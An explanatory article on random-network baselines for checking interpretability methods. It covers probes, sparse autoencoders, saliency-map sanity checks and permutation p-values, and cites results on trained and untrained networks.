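# Random-network baselines for judging whether interpretability methods find real structure

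## What interpretability methods report, and why their results are hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network represents internally and how it gets from its input to its output. A typical finding is that a certain layer encodes the grammatical role of each word, or that a certain internal unit is active on Arabic text. Most findings come with a score, but there are no known correct answers to check them against. Engineers choose a network's design and training data, but a training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it and doesn't record what they represent.

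A random baseline is a partial substitute for the answer key. It is the score a method gets when a researcher runs it on a network that has learned nothing, or sets part of the method itself at random. Suppose a method scores 0.90 on a trained network. If it scores 0.50 on a random one, the difference has something to do with training. If it scores 0.87, the 0.90 is little evidence of what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found similarly close scores for sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools.

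### From a sentence to activations

A language model given the sentence "The train from Paris was late" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each word is one token. The model then replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, which it looks up in a table that has one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Most current language models are transformers. In a small transformer, each embedding might hold 512 numbers, so the sentence would become six vectors of 512 numbers each.

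The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, so the vector above "late" can pick up information from "train" and "Paris". The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. People usually mean the intermediate numbers in this operation when they talk about the network's neurons. Each part adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that continues through all the layers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector above "late" into a probability for every possible next token.

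An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input or token. The sentence produces six activations at each layer.

The numbers in the matrices and in the embedding table are the network's weights. At the start, a program draws most of them at random, which is called random initialisation. Training then repeatedly runs text through the network, measures how badly it predicts each next token (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An untrained network, or step-0 network, still has its initial weights. Given the sentence about the train, it produces six vectors at every layer and a probability for every next token, although the probabilities are useless. Any method that takes activations as input will therefore also run on an untrained network.

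### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. To find out whether a middle layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, a researcher collects the activations of a few thousand tokens, labels each token, and looks for a vector w and a number b such that w·x + b is positive when the activation x belongs to a noun and negative for a verb. This probe is linear, meaning that its boundary between nouns and verbs in the space of activations is flat. Its accuracy is the share of tokens it labels correctly among those not used to fit it. For a quantity such as latitude, the probe is a linear regression, and the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variation that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

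High accuracy from a linear probe means that a linear function can extract the information from the activations. It doesn't show whether training put the information there or whether the network uses it. Researchers must also name the property in advance, which is awkward when the aim is to discover what a network represents.

### Superposition

The simplest way to discover features without naming them first is to inspect neurons one at a time, but this often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

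A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible when few features are active at once. A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the network tracks, such as "this text is in French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, where two features, f₁ and f₂, each either on (1) or off (0), have to share a single number h. If they are stored as h = f₁ − f₂, then h is 1 when only the first is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when both are off. Applying ReLU to h recovers the first feature, and applying it to −h recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel.

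If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, this reading has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 when p is 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features get rarer. The best linear reading of the same number has an R² of one half for every p, so a mediocre linear probe score does not prove that a feature is missing.

Small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained one to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, since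 the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the features interfere with one another, so each active feature looks like a faint activation of the others.

### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a very long list, one could try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. In its basic form it is two lines of arithmetic:

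z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is an activation, E and b make up the encoder, and D and c make up the decoder. The vector z is much longer than x and mostly zeros. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and an active latent adds its decoder direction (a column of D) to the reconstruction x̂. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs had 73,728 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the activations.

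Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in z, with λ setting their relative weight. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. Either way, the objective doesn't measure what the directions mean or how the network goes on to use x. Researchers hope that directions which can reconstruct activations using few active entries will turn out to be the network's own features.

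Researchers judge the result by several scores. L0 is the average number of latents active at once; Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a large set of SAE tests, recommend comparing SAEs across values from 20 to 200. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

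where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE gets 1, and one that always outputs the average activation gets 0.

Loss recovered is a measure closer to the network's behaviour. The researcher replaces x with x̂ while the network runs and checks how much worse its predictions get. If N is the normal loss, S is the loss after the swap, and Z is the loss with the activation set to zero, the score is (Z − S) / (Z − N). For example, when N is 3, Z is 10 and S is 3.7, the score is 0.9. The score assumes that the network predicts well, and Heap and colleagues point out that it makes no sense for a randomised one.

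The auto-interpretability score is meant to measure whether a latent corresponds to something a person would recognise, which none of these numbers does. It measures how well a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts where the latent is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they showed a language model 40 short snippets with the active tokens marked, and it wrote a description. A scoring model then received the description with other snippets and had to sort those that activate the latent from those that do not.

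The sorting comes in two forms. In detection, the scorer judges whether the latent becomes active anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, each snippet has certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. With equal numbers of right and wrong cases, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. One latent, which Paulo and colleagues' pipeline described as marking feminine third-person pronouns and nouns that indicate a female presence, scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, with a rambling description about nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68 and 0.56. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Instead of accuracy, some papers give the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random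 positive case above a random negative one. Guessing again gives 0.5.

The scores agree with human judgement to a degree, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection across 81 descriptions that people also rated. A description that picks out the right words but misses the contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Still, both scores measure only how well a description fits a pattern of activity. A latent that is active only on the token "Paris" is easy to describe and could score very well, even though the token's identity was in the input before any layer ran.

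### Why nobody can look up the true features

Interpretability methods for language models are hard to check because there is no known answer to test them against. Karvonen and colleagues say that researchers optimise stand-ins such as sparsity and reconstruction because ground-truth labels for a model's internal features do not exist. An SAE of unlimited size could score perfectly on both without explaining anything, by giving every activation its own latent and reconstructing it with only that latent active.

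The results are hard to check partly because, when directions outnumber dimensions, there are many ways to write the same vector as a sum of them, and the activations are not labelled with the right one. The field also has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last, though they admitted it was slightly circular.

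Toy models are the exception, because the researcher puts the features in by hand and can check whether a method recovers them. Bricken and colleagues relied on toy models early on for this reason. For the real transformer, they looked for a single number they could use to judge whether their SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. Instead, they read examples, counted how often latents were active, and measured how well the SAE reconstructed its input.

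Complaints about missing checks are older than SAEs. Morcos and Leavitt argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the field rarely stated what result would count against a claim. They used saliency maps as a cautionary example. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after researchers re-initialised all the network's weights.

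### Four senses of "structure"

The structure a method finds in activations may have come from different sources. Suppose a linear probe recovers the latitude and longitude of Paris from a network's activations as it processes the sentence about the train.

A probe that predicts a place's coordinates from a model's activations may have recovered structure inherited from the input data or the token embeddings. "Paris" has the same embedding every time, and a probe may be able to get the coordinates from that alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes an experiment on place names with Pythia-160m, a small open model. The embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had run.

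The probe can also be applied to the vector above "late", a word that carries no information about France. Attention mixes earlier tokens into later ones, so this vector will generally contain some trace of "Paris" even if the layers are random. This is architectural structure, which the network's design produces whatever its weights. The residual stream has a similar effect because it carries the embedding upward past each layer. When the experimenters kept Pythia's embeddings and randomised its layers, the probe on place names still reached about 0.38 at the last layer.

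Learned structure is present because of training. In the same experiment the trained model's final layers did better than the randomised ones, and that surplus is what the trained layers contributed. (The embeddings are a product of training too. The 0.45 is inherited from the point of view of the layers and learned from the point of view of the whole network, so anyone making a claim about learning has to say which part of the network they mean.)

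Finally, there is used structure, which the network relies on to produce its output. A network could learn the coordinates of Paris during training without using them in its predictions. To test whether it uses them, researchers can shift the activation until the probe gives the coordinates of Rome, then check whether the predictions change to match. Bricken and colleagues ran this type of test because their latents might have reflected only the training text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. When they removed that latent's contribution from the activations, the network got worse at predicting Arabic script.

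Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale that reflects the same worry. A claim reaches the lowest level if some formula predicts the feature better with the activations than without them. The fifth level requires that changing the feature changes behaviour as expected. The sixth also requires the explanation to predict the results of interventions that nobody used to build it. A probe's accuracy is evidence for claims near the bottom of the scale, but people often cite it to support claims near the top.

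### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of the general problem comes from neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead fish in a brain scanner. They showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, for ten seconds each with rests in between, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Then they ran a standard analysis, which divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels and tests each one for a change in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at a threshold of p < 0.001. Several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

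The error was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. A one-in-a-thousand threshold applied 8,064 times will pass about eight voxels by chance. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like a brain region. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels survived, even at a very lax threshold of 0.25. According to Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, referees had trouble looking past the use of a fish, but the paper was published and won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2012.

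The salmon served as a null model, a system without the claimed structure that shows what score a method produces in its absence. An untrained network can do the same job for interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example deliberately repeats the original mistake of running many tests without correcting for their number. Researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through BERT, an older language model, with random weights, and tested many summary measures of its activations for correlation with whether the review was positive. Some passed at p < 0.05, but the correlations were weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction.

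Most results on random networks are harder to dismiss than the dead salmon result. The salmon's brain received no information about the photographs, whereas a random network does receive the sentence, and every activation is a fixed function of it. A probe that extracts coordinates from those activations has made no statistical error, since the information is there, and more data would only make the result more significant. The mistake, where there is one, is often in inferring from the score what the network learned or uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between score and claim as one of several failures. The failure it treats as most basic is that incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which correcting for the number of tests cannot fix.

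## Kinds of random baseline and what each leaves intact

A random baseline removes some structure and keeps the rest, so a comparison with it tests only the structure it removed. In the place-name experiment on Pythia-160m, for instance, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured only what the layers added.

### Random weights

The simplest baseline is an untrained network. It lacks everything training put into the weights, including the learned embeddings, but it keeps the identity of each token, since "Paris" has the same random embedding wherever it occurs. The step-0 weights of the Pythia models are public, so anyone can run this comparison on them.

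One drawback of the step-0 baseline is that training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, and size affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer. A trained network might score differently from its step-0 version partly because its weights are larger. Heap and colleagues therefore also used re-randomised networks, replacing each trained weight matrix with normally distributed noise of the same mean and variance. This keeps the typical size of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so a row that detected something specific no longer does. It also removes unusually large weights and correlations between rows.

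On the SAE measures, the re-randomised networks came closer to the trained network than the step-0 network did, most clearly in the L1 norm (a sum of absolute values) for the larger models. Heap and colleagues speculated that weight size was the reason. If they are right, part of any gap between a trained network and its step-0 version has little to do with what the network learned.

They also made re-randomised networks that kept the trained embedding table and the trained final matrix that produces the next-token probabilities. This is the right baseline for claims about what the layers compute, but a poor one for claims about what training as a whole achieved.

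A narrower option is to re-initialise a single block, such as one layer's MLP, and leave everything else trained. This can test whether a finding depends on that block. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around the random block, so only the block's own contribution is replaced with noise. But later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training, so a fall in the score may reflect general damage rather than the loss of a specific computation.

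*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also counts partly trained checkpoints as null models. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through training. It can lack the ability under study even though its weights aren't random. If a researcher claims to have found how a network adds numbers, but the same method scores equally well on a checkpoint that cannot yet add, the score is weak evidence for the claim.

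### Random axes, inputs and labels

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and rotate the activations. They draw a random orthogonal matrix Q and replace every activation x with Qx. This preserves all lengths and angles, because (Qx)·(Qy) = x·y, but it makes each coordinate a mixture of all the original ones.

This makes rotation a good null model for claims about individual neurons. If the rotated coordinates look as interpretable as the neurons did, the neurons weren't special. Rotation can't test a linear probe, because if w·x + b separates nouns from verbs, (Qw)·(Qx) + b separates them equally well. It can't test an SAE either, because replacing the encoder E with EQᵀ and the decoder D with QD (and rotating the output offset c) gives the same latents and the same reconstruction error.

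Random-input baselines instead keep the trained network and replace or scramble its inputs. In one control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random noise vector each time it occurred, so "Paris" no longer had a consistent embedding. Auto-interpretability scores fell almost to chance, as expected, which rules out a scoring pipeline that rates everything highly. The control cannot separate learned structure from inherited structure, because it removes the consistent inputs that both depend on. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) shuffled the pixels of images, which keeps their colours but removes their shapes, and also ran a test that re-initialised ten randomly chosen layers.

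Shuffling labels can mean two things, which are easy to confuse. A researcher can shuffle the labels used to train a probe and leave the network unchanged. The probe's score then shows how well it can do when activations and labels have no real relation, and repeating the shuffle many times gives a permutation test. Control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise, are a related method. Alternatively, the researcher can shuffle the labels used to train the network itself and retrain it from scratch. The resulting network has undergone real training and has weights of a realistic size, but it has memorised a meaningless assignment of labels to inputs. Retraining a large model this way takes a lot of compute.

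Finally, a baseline can randomize part of the method and leave the network unchanged. Examples are an SAE with frozen random directions and a heat map of pure noise included in a comparison of image explanations.

| Baseline | What it destroys | What it keeps | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 network | Everything learned, including embeddings | Architecture, token identity, initial weight sizes | Does the score depend on training? |
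| Re-randomised network | The arrangement of all weights | Architecture, token identity, mean and variance of each matrix | Does it depend on more than the size of the trained weights? |
| Re-randomised network with trained embeddings | The arrangement of weights in the layers | Embeddings and final matrix | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One re-initialised block | What that block learned | All other weights | Does the finding depend on this block? |
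| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network learned later | Whatever it had learned by then | Did the structure appear together with the ability? |
| Random rotation | The original axes | Lengths and angles | Are individual neurons special? |
| Random inputs | Consistent token vectors, or the order of pixels | Trained weights | Can the score fall at all? |
| Shuffled labels for a probe | The link between activations and labels | The network and the type of probe | How well can the probe do by chance? |
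| Shuffled labels for the network | The link between inputs and correct labels | Architecture, inputs, training procedure | Does the explanation reflect what the network learned about the labels? |
| Random parts in the method | Some or all of the method's fitted values | The network and its activations | Does fitting those parts improve the score? |

### The saliency-map tests of 2018

Random weights and shuffled training labels became well-known baselines through work on saliency maps, which score each pixel's importance to a classifier's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods for making these maps. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much a class's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the layers but sets negative values to zero at every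 ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Integrated gradients sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. GradCAM produces a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image), and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

The weight test assumes that a method that explains what a network has learned should give a different map once that learning is gone. Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised Inception v3, an object-recognition network, block by block from the output downwards until no learned weights were left. At each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest intact, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained to recognise handwritten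 digits and items of clothing.

Maps from the gradient and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had become random, and the old and new maps ranked pixels similarly when the comparison ignored the scores' signs. When the signs were included, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

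For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could have mistaken them for sensible explanations. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of medical scans, where an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned at random does not explain the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

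They also ran an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that highlights sharp transitions in a picture. It involves no network and no training, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. A very small network shows why this can happen. It slides one 3×3 filter w over an image x, applies ReLU at every position, and adds up the results:

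l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Each pixel affects nine neighbouring positions. The gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the positions where the ReLU is active. In an even patch of sky, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. At an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient differs there and the edge shows up in the map. The outline combines inherited and architectural structure, and it doesn't require a trained filter.

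Multiplying the gradient by the input can also make a method's picture look plausible. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the image dominated the product. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the background is zero, so the product is zero outside the digit whatever the gradient is.

These tests compare explanations, whereas most random baselines for language models compare scores. A probe or an SAE would pass a test of the 2018 kind almost automatically, because a probe fitted to an untrained network has different weights from one fitted to the trained network, and SAEs fitted to the two networks have different directions. Yet Heap and colleagues found that the scores can stay nearly the same.

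### Objections and later versions

Adebayo and colleagues reported a first version of the weight test in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Before the full paper came out, Sundararajan and Taly published a short reply. *A Note about* (2018) showed that integrated gradients is sensitive to random weights if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The full paper reports the comparison with and without signs, and its finding about signs agrees with theirs. A method can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the researcher takes absolute values first.

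The task also matters. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the same method could do well or badly depending on the network and the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, gave a reason. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do so too, because nothing else is there. In this case, similar maps are not evidence against the method.

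Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled the pair as espresso. A network trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network but both pictures for a random one, and plain gradients did the same. Both methods therefore pass on these tasks, and the weight test gives no reason to prefer either. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that an explanation must depend on the network, but thought this requirement might be too weak to separate the existing methods.

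Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, do badly when the top layers are random. Yet in a test on 1,000 photographs, they were much better than the gradient and integrated gradients at finding regions that mattered. When the researchers blurred the regions that these methods ranked highest, the classifier's confidence fell more sharply. (Five of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP.)

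They traced part of the conflict to the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. SSIM works patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. SSIM then registers a large change, which counts in the method's favour. A map of pure noise would get an excellent result while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with being faithful to the network.

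Another problem is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers trained, and channels with large activations there tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for a single unit with random weights. Suppose one group of inputs to the unit has activations at least K times as large as those of another group. The chance that the weaker group contributes more is then at most the tail probability beyond K of a Cauchy distribution whose scale is the square root of the ratio of the group sizes. With groups of equal size and K = 10, this bound is about 3%. The random layers change the output, but the same regions of the image usually still drive it, so an accurate explanation should still highlight them. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 in VGG-16, another image classifier, the maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and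 a golf flagstick and ignored grass and the surface of a lake.

Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, make the effect stronger. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34, which has many of them, left the network's scores for the 1,000 object classes strongly correlated with the original scores. The explanation hardly changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour hadn't changed much either. The same reasoning applies to transformers, where the residual stream is a skip connection around every attention and MLP block.

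Binder and colleagues concluded that the weight test can show whether random weights affect an explanation at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. That seems right, though their blurring test is itself an imperfect way to compare methods. As they acknowledge, a partly blurred photograph is also unlike anything the network was trained on, and different ways of hiding a region give different results. Their noise and large-activation arguments are stronger reasons not to rank methods this way, because they don't depend on the blurring test.

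Two later versions of the test were designed to repair it. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised from the bottom up, which removes the strongly active features early. In their "smooth" version, they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove noisy methods' advantage. Gradient-based methods then looked worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet.

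Their "efficient" version drops similarity measures altogether. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises once all the weights are random:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

The idea is that a fully random network gives less certain outputs, so a faithful explanation of it should be less orderly too. Under this version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, reversing the 2018 result. No method was best on every network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues also tested a random map that ignored the network. It should have ranked last every time, but in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) ranked slightly below it.

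To check the tests themselves, they measured how consistent each test's results were under small disturbances and how well it reacted to large ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The new versions usually did better than the original, but often only slightly. In one comparison on VGG-16, the efficient version scored 0.55, the smooth version 0.53 and the original 0.52. All the explanation methods changed at least somewhat when the weights became random, so they all passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues had recommended. That test is sound enough as a minimum requirement, but it doesn't help anyone choose among these methods.

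The disagreement over measures has continued. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared maps from a method called SplitLRP before and after. Rank correlation between the maps was 1.00, and a measure based on the direction of edges gave 0.99, but SSIM gave between 0.45 and 0.56, a substantial change. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead treats an explanation as a distribution over paths from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and randomised networks. This distance separated the two networks even where their heat maps looked alike, so some of the insensitivity seen in 2018 may arise when a method reduces its calculation to a single picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats the two original tests as necessary but not sufficient.

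### From a comparison to a p-value

A comparison with one random network leaves open whether another draw of the weights would have scored differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a Monte Carlo test, meaning one that uses repeated random draws, to deal with this. The researcher chooses a score and a type of random network, then runs the method on the trained network to get the observed score. Next come B random networks, with the whole method run afresh on each, including the fitting of any probe. The p-value is

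p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches 0.84 accuracy on the trained network and at least 0.84 on two of 20 random networks. Then p = (1 + 2)/(20 + 1), or about 0.14, so the trained network's score isn't unusual for random networks of this type.

The 1s in the formula count the trained network as one more draw. If training did not affect the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the 21 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/21. Without the 1s, p would be 0 whenever the trained network came first, which 20 draws cannot justify. With them, the test wrongly rejects at the 5% level at most 5% of the time, for any B.

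However, B also sets the smallest p-value the test can produce, 1/(B + 1). For B = 20 this is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it as a reason why B need not be large. That holds for a single test, but researchers usually test every layer, and BERT's standard version has 12. A Bonferroni correction, the simplest safeguard against false positives from many tests, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer would need a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With B = 20 no layer can reach that, even if the trained network's score is far above all 20 null scores.

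Raising B to 100 lowers the minimum p-value to 1/101, about 0.0099, which is still above the corrected threshold of 0.05/12, or 1/240. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used B = 100 in its experiments on BERT, so none of its results for individual layers could pass this correction, however large the trained network's advantage. To pass, the researcher needs at least 239 random networks.

That is manageable for probes, because one random network supplies activations for all 12 layers, but it is a lot of work for SAEs, which researchers have to train again on every network. Researchers can use fewer networks by comparing only each network's highest score across layers. This is a single test, so B = 20 is enough to reach p = 0.048, but a positive result shows only that some layer does better than random, not which one.

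A low p-value can't be interpreted without knowing which baseline produced it. It is evidence only that the trained network is not a typical draw from the chosen type of random network, and any difference between them could be responsible. If the null models are step-0 networks, one possible cause is the size of the weights. Using re-randomised networks removes most of that concern, and keeping the trained embeddings rules out the embeddings as an explanation.

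The p-value also doesn't measure how much training contributed. Suppose two probes are trained for different tasks, and guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50 on both. Each probe reaches 0.88 on the trained network and is tested against 100 random networks. On the first task, the random networks average 0.55 and all score below 0.88. On the second, they all score between 0.865 and 0.875. Both probes get p = 0.0099 because the trained network beats every random network. But its advantage over the random average is 0.33 on the first task and about 0.01 on the second, where random networks already achieve nearly all of the improvement over guessing.

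Researchers therefore have to report an effect size alongside the p-value, and the choice of effect size matters. A common choice is the z-score, which is the observed score minus the average null score, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. It can be very large even if the trained network does only slightly better, when the random networks all score nearly the same. In the place-name experiment, the final layers of Pythia-160m reached a z-score of about 25 against networks with random layers, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. The raw difference in accuracy or R² shows how much better the trained network did.

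## How accurate probes are on untrained networks

A probe's accuracy shows how well one type of classifier, trained on a given number of labelled examples, can predict a property from activations. Chance is usually too low a baseline for judging that accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the probe labels each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on. A common English scheme has 45 tags, so uniform guessing is right about 2% of the time. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) got 89.9% of tags right by giving each word the tag it had most often in the training sentences. A probe with 94% accuracy therefore beats this lookup table by only about four points, though it beats chance by about 92.

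A probe can learn the lookup table from an untrained network because each word has its own fixed random vector. Zhang and Bowman's probes reached 90.2% accuracy on random embeddings with no layers on top, and 90.6% on the embeddings of their best-trained language model.

### Untrained sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, studied sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one vector. Most were bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time, both forwards and backwards, and update a vector as they go. The researchers trained encoders on translation and several other tasks, then fitted probes for ten properties, with 100,000 training sentences for each. They also probed encoders with random weights, but these still received word embeddings that a separate system, fastText, had learned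 from text, so only the part above the embeddings was untrained.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for seven of the ten tasks. Both LSTMs form the sentence vector by taking the largest value of each coordinate across the words. The trained LSTM learned to translate English into French.

| Task | Always giving the commonest answer | Average of word embeddings | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
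|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Have two neighbouring words swapped places? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Is one noun or verb an intruder? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Which of 1,000 words does the sentence contain? | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

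A probe for tense does almost as well on averaged word embeddings as on the trained network, so the network's accuracy, though far above chance, reflects structure inherited from the embeddings. Conneau and colleagues point out that verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common one, so a probe can do well without finding the main verb.

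In the intruder task, the probe has to detect whether a random noun or verb has been replaced with another that is about as common next to the same neighbours. An average of embeddings barely beats guessing, while the untrained LSTM reaches 73.3% and training adds nothing. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture must help, but they couldn't say how. Knowing word positions shouldn't be enough, because the intruder can be anywhere. On a set of sentences that people had also judged, the probe on the untrained network classified 83% as modified, whereas people judged 62% to be intact.

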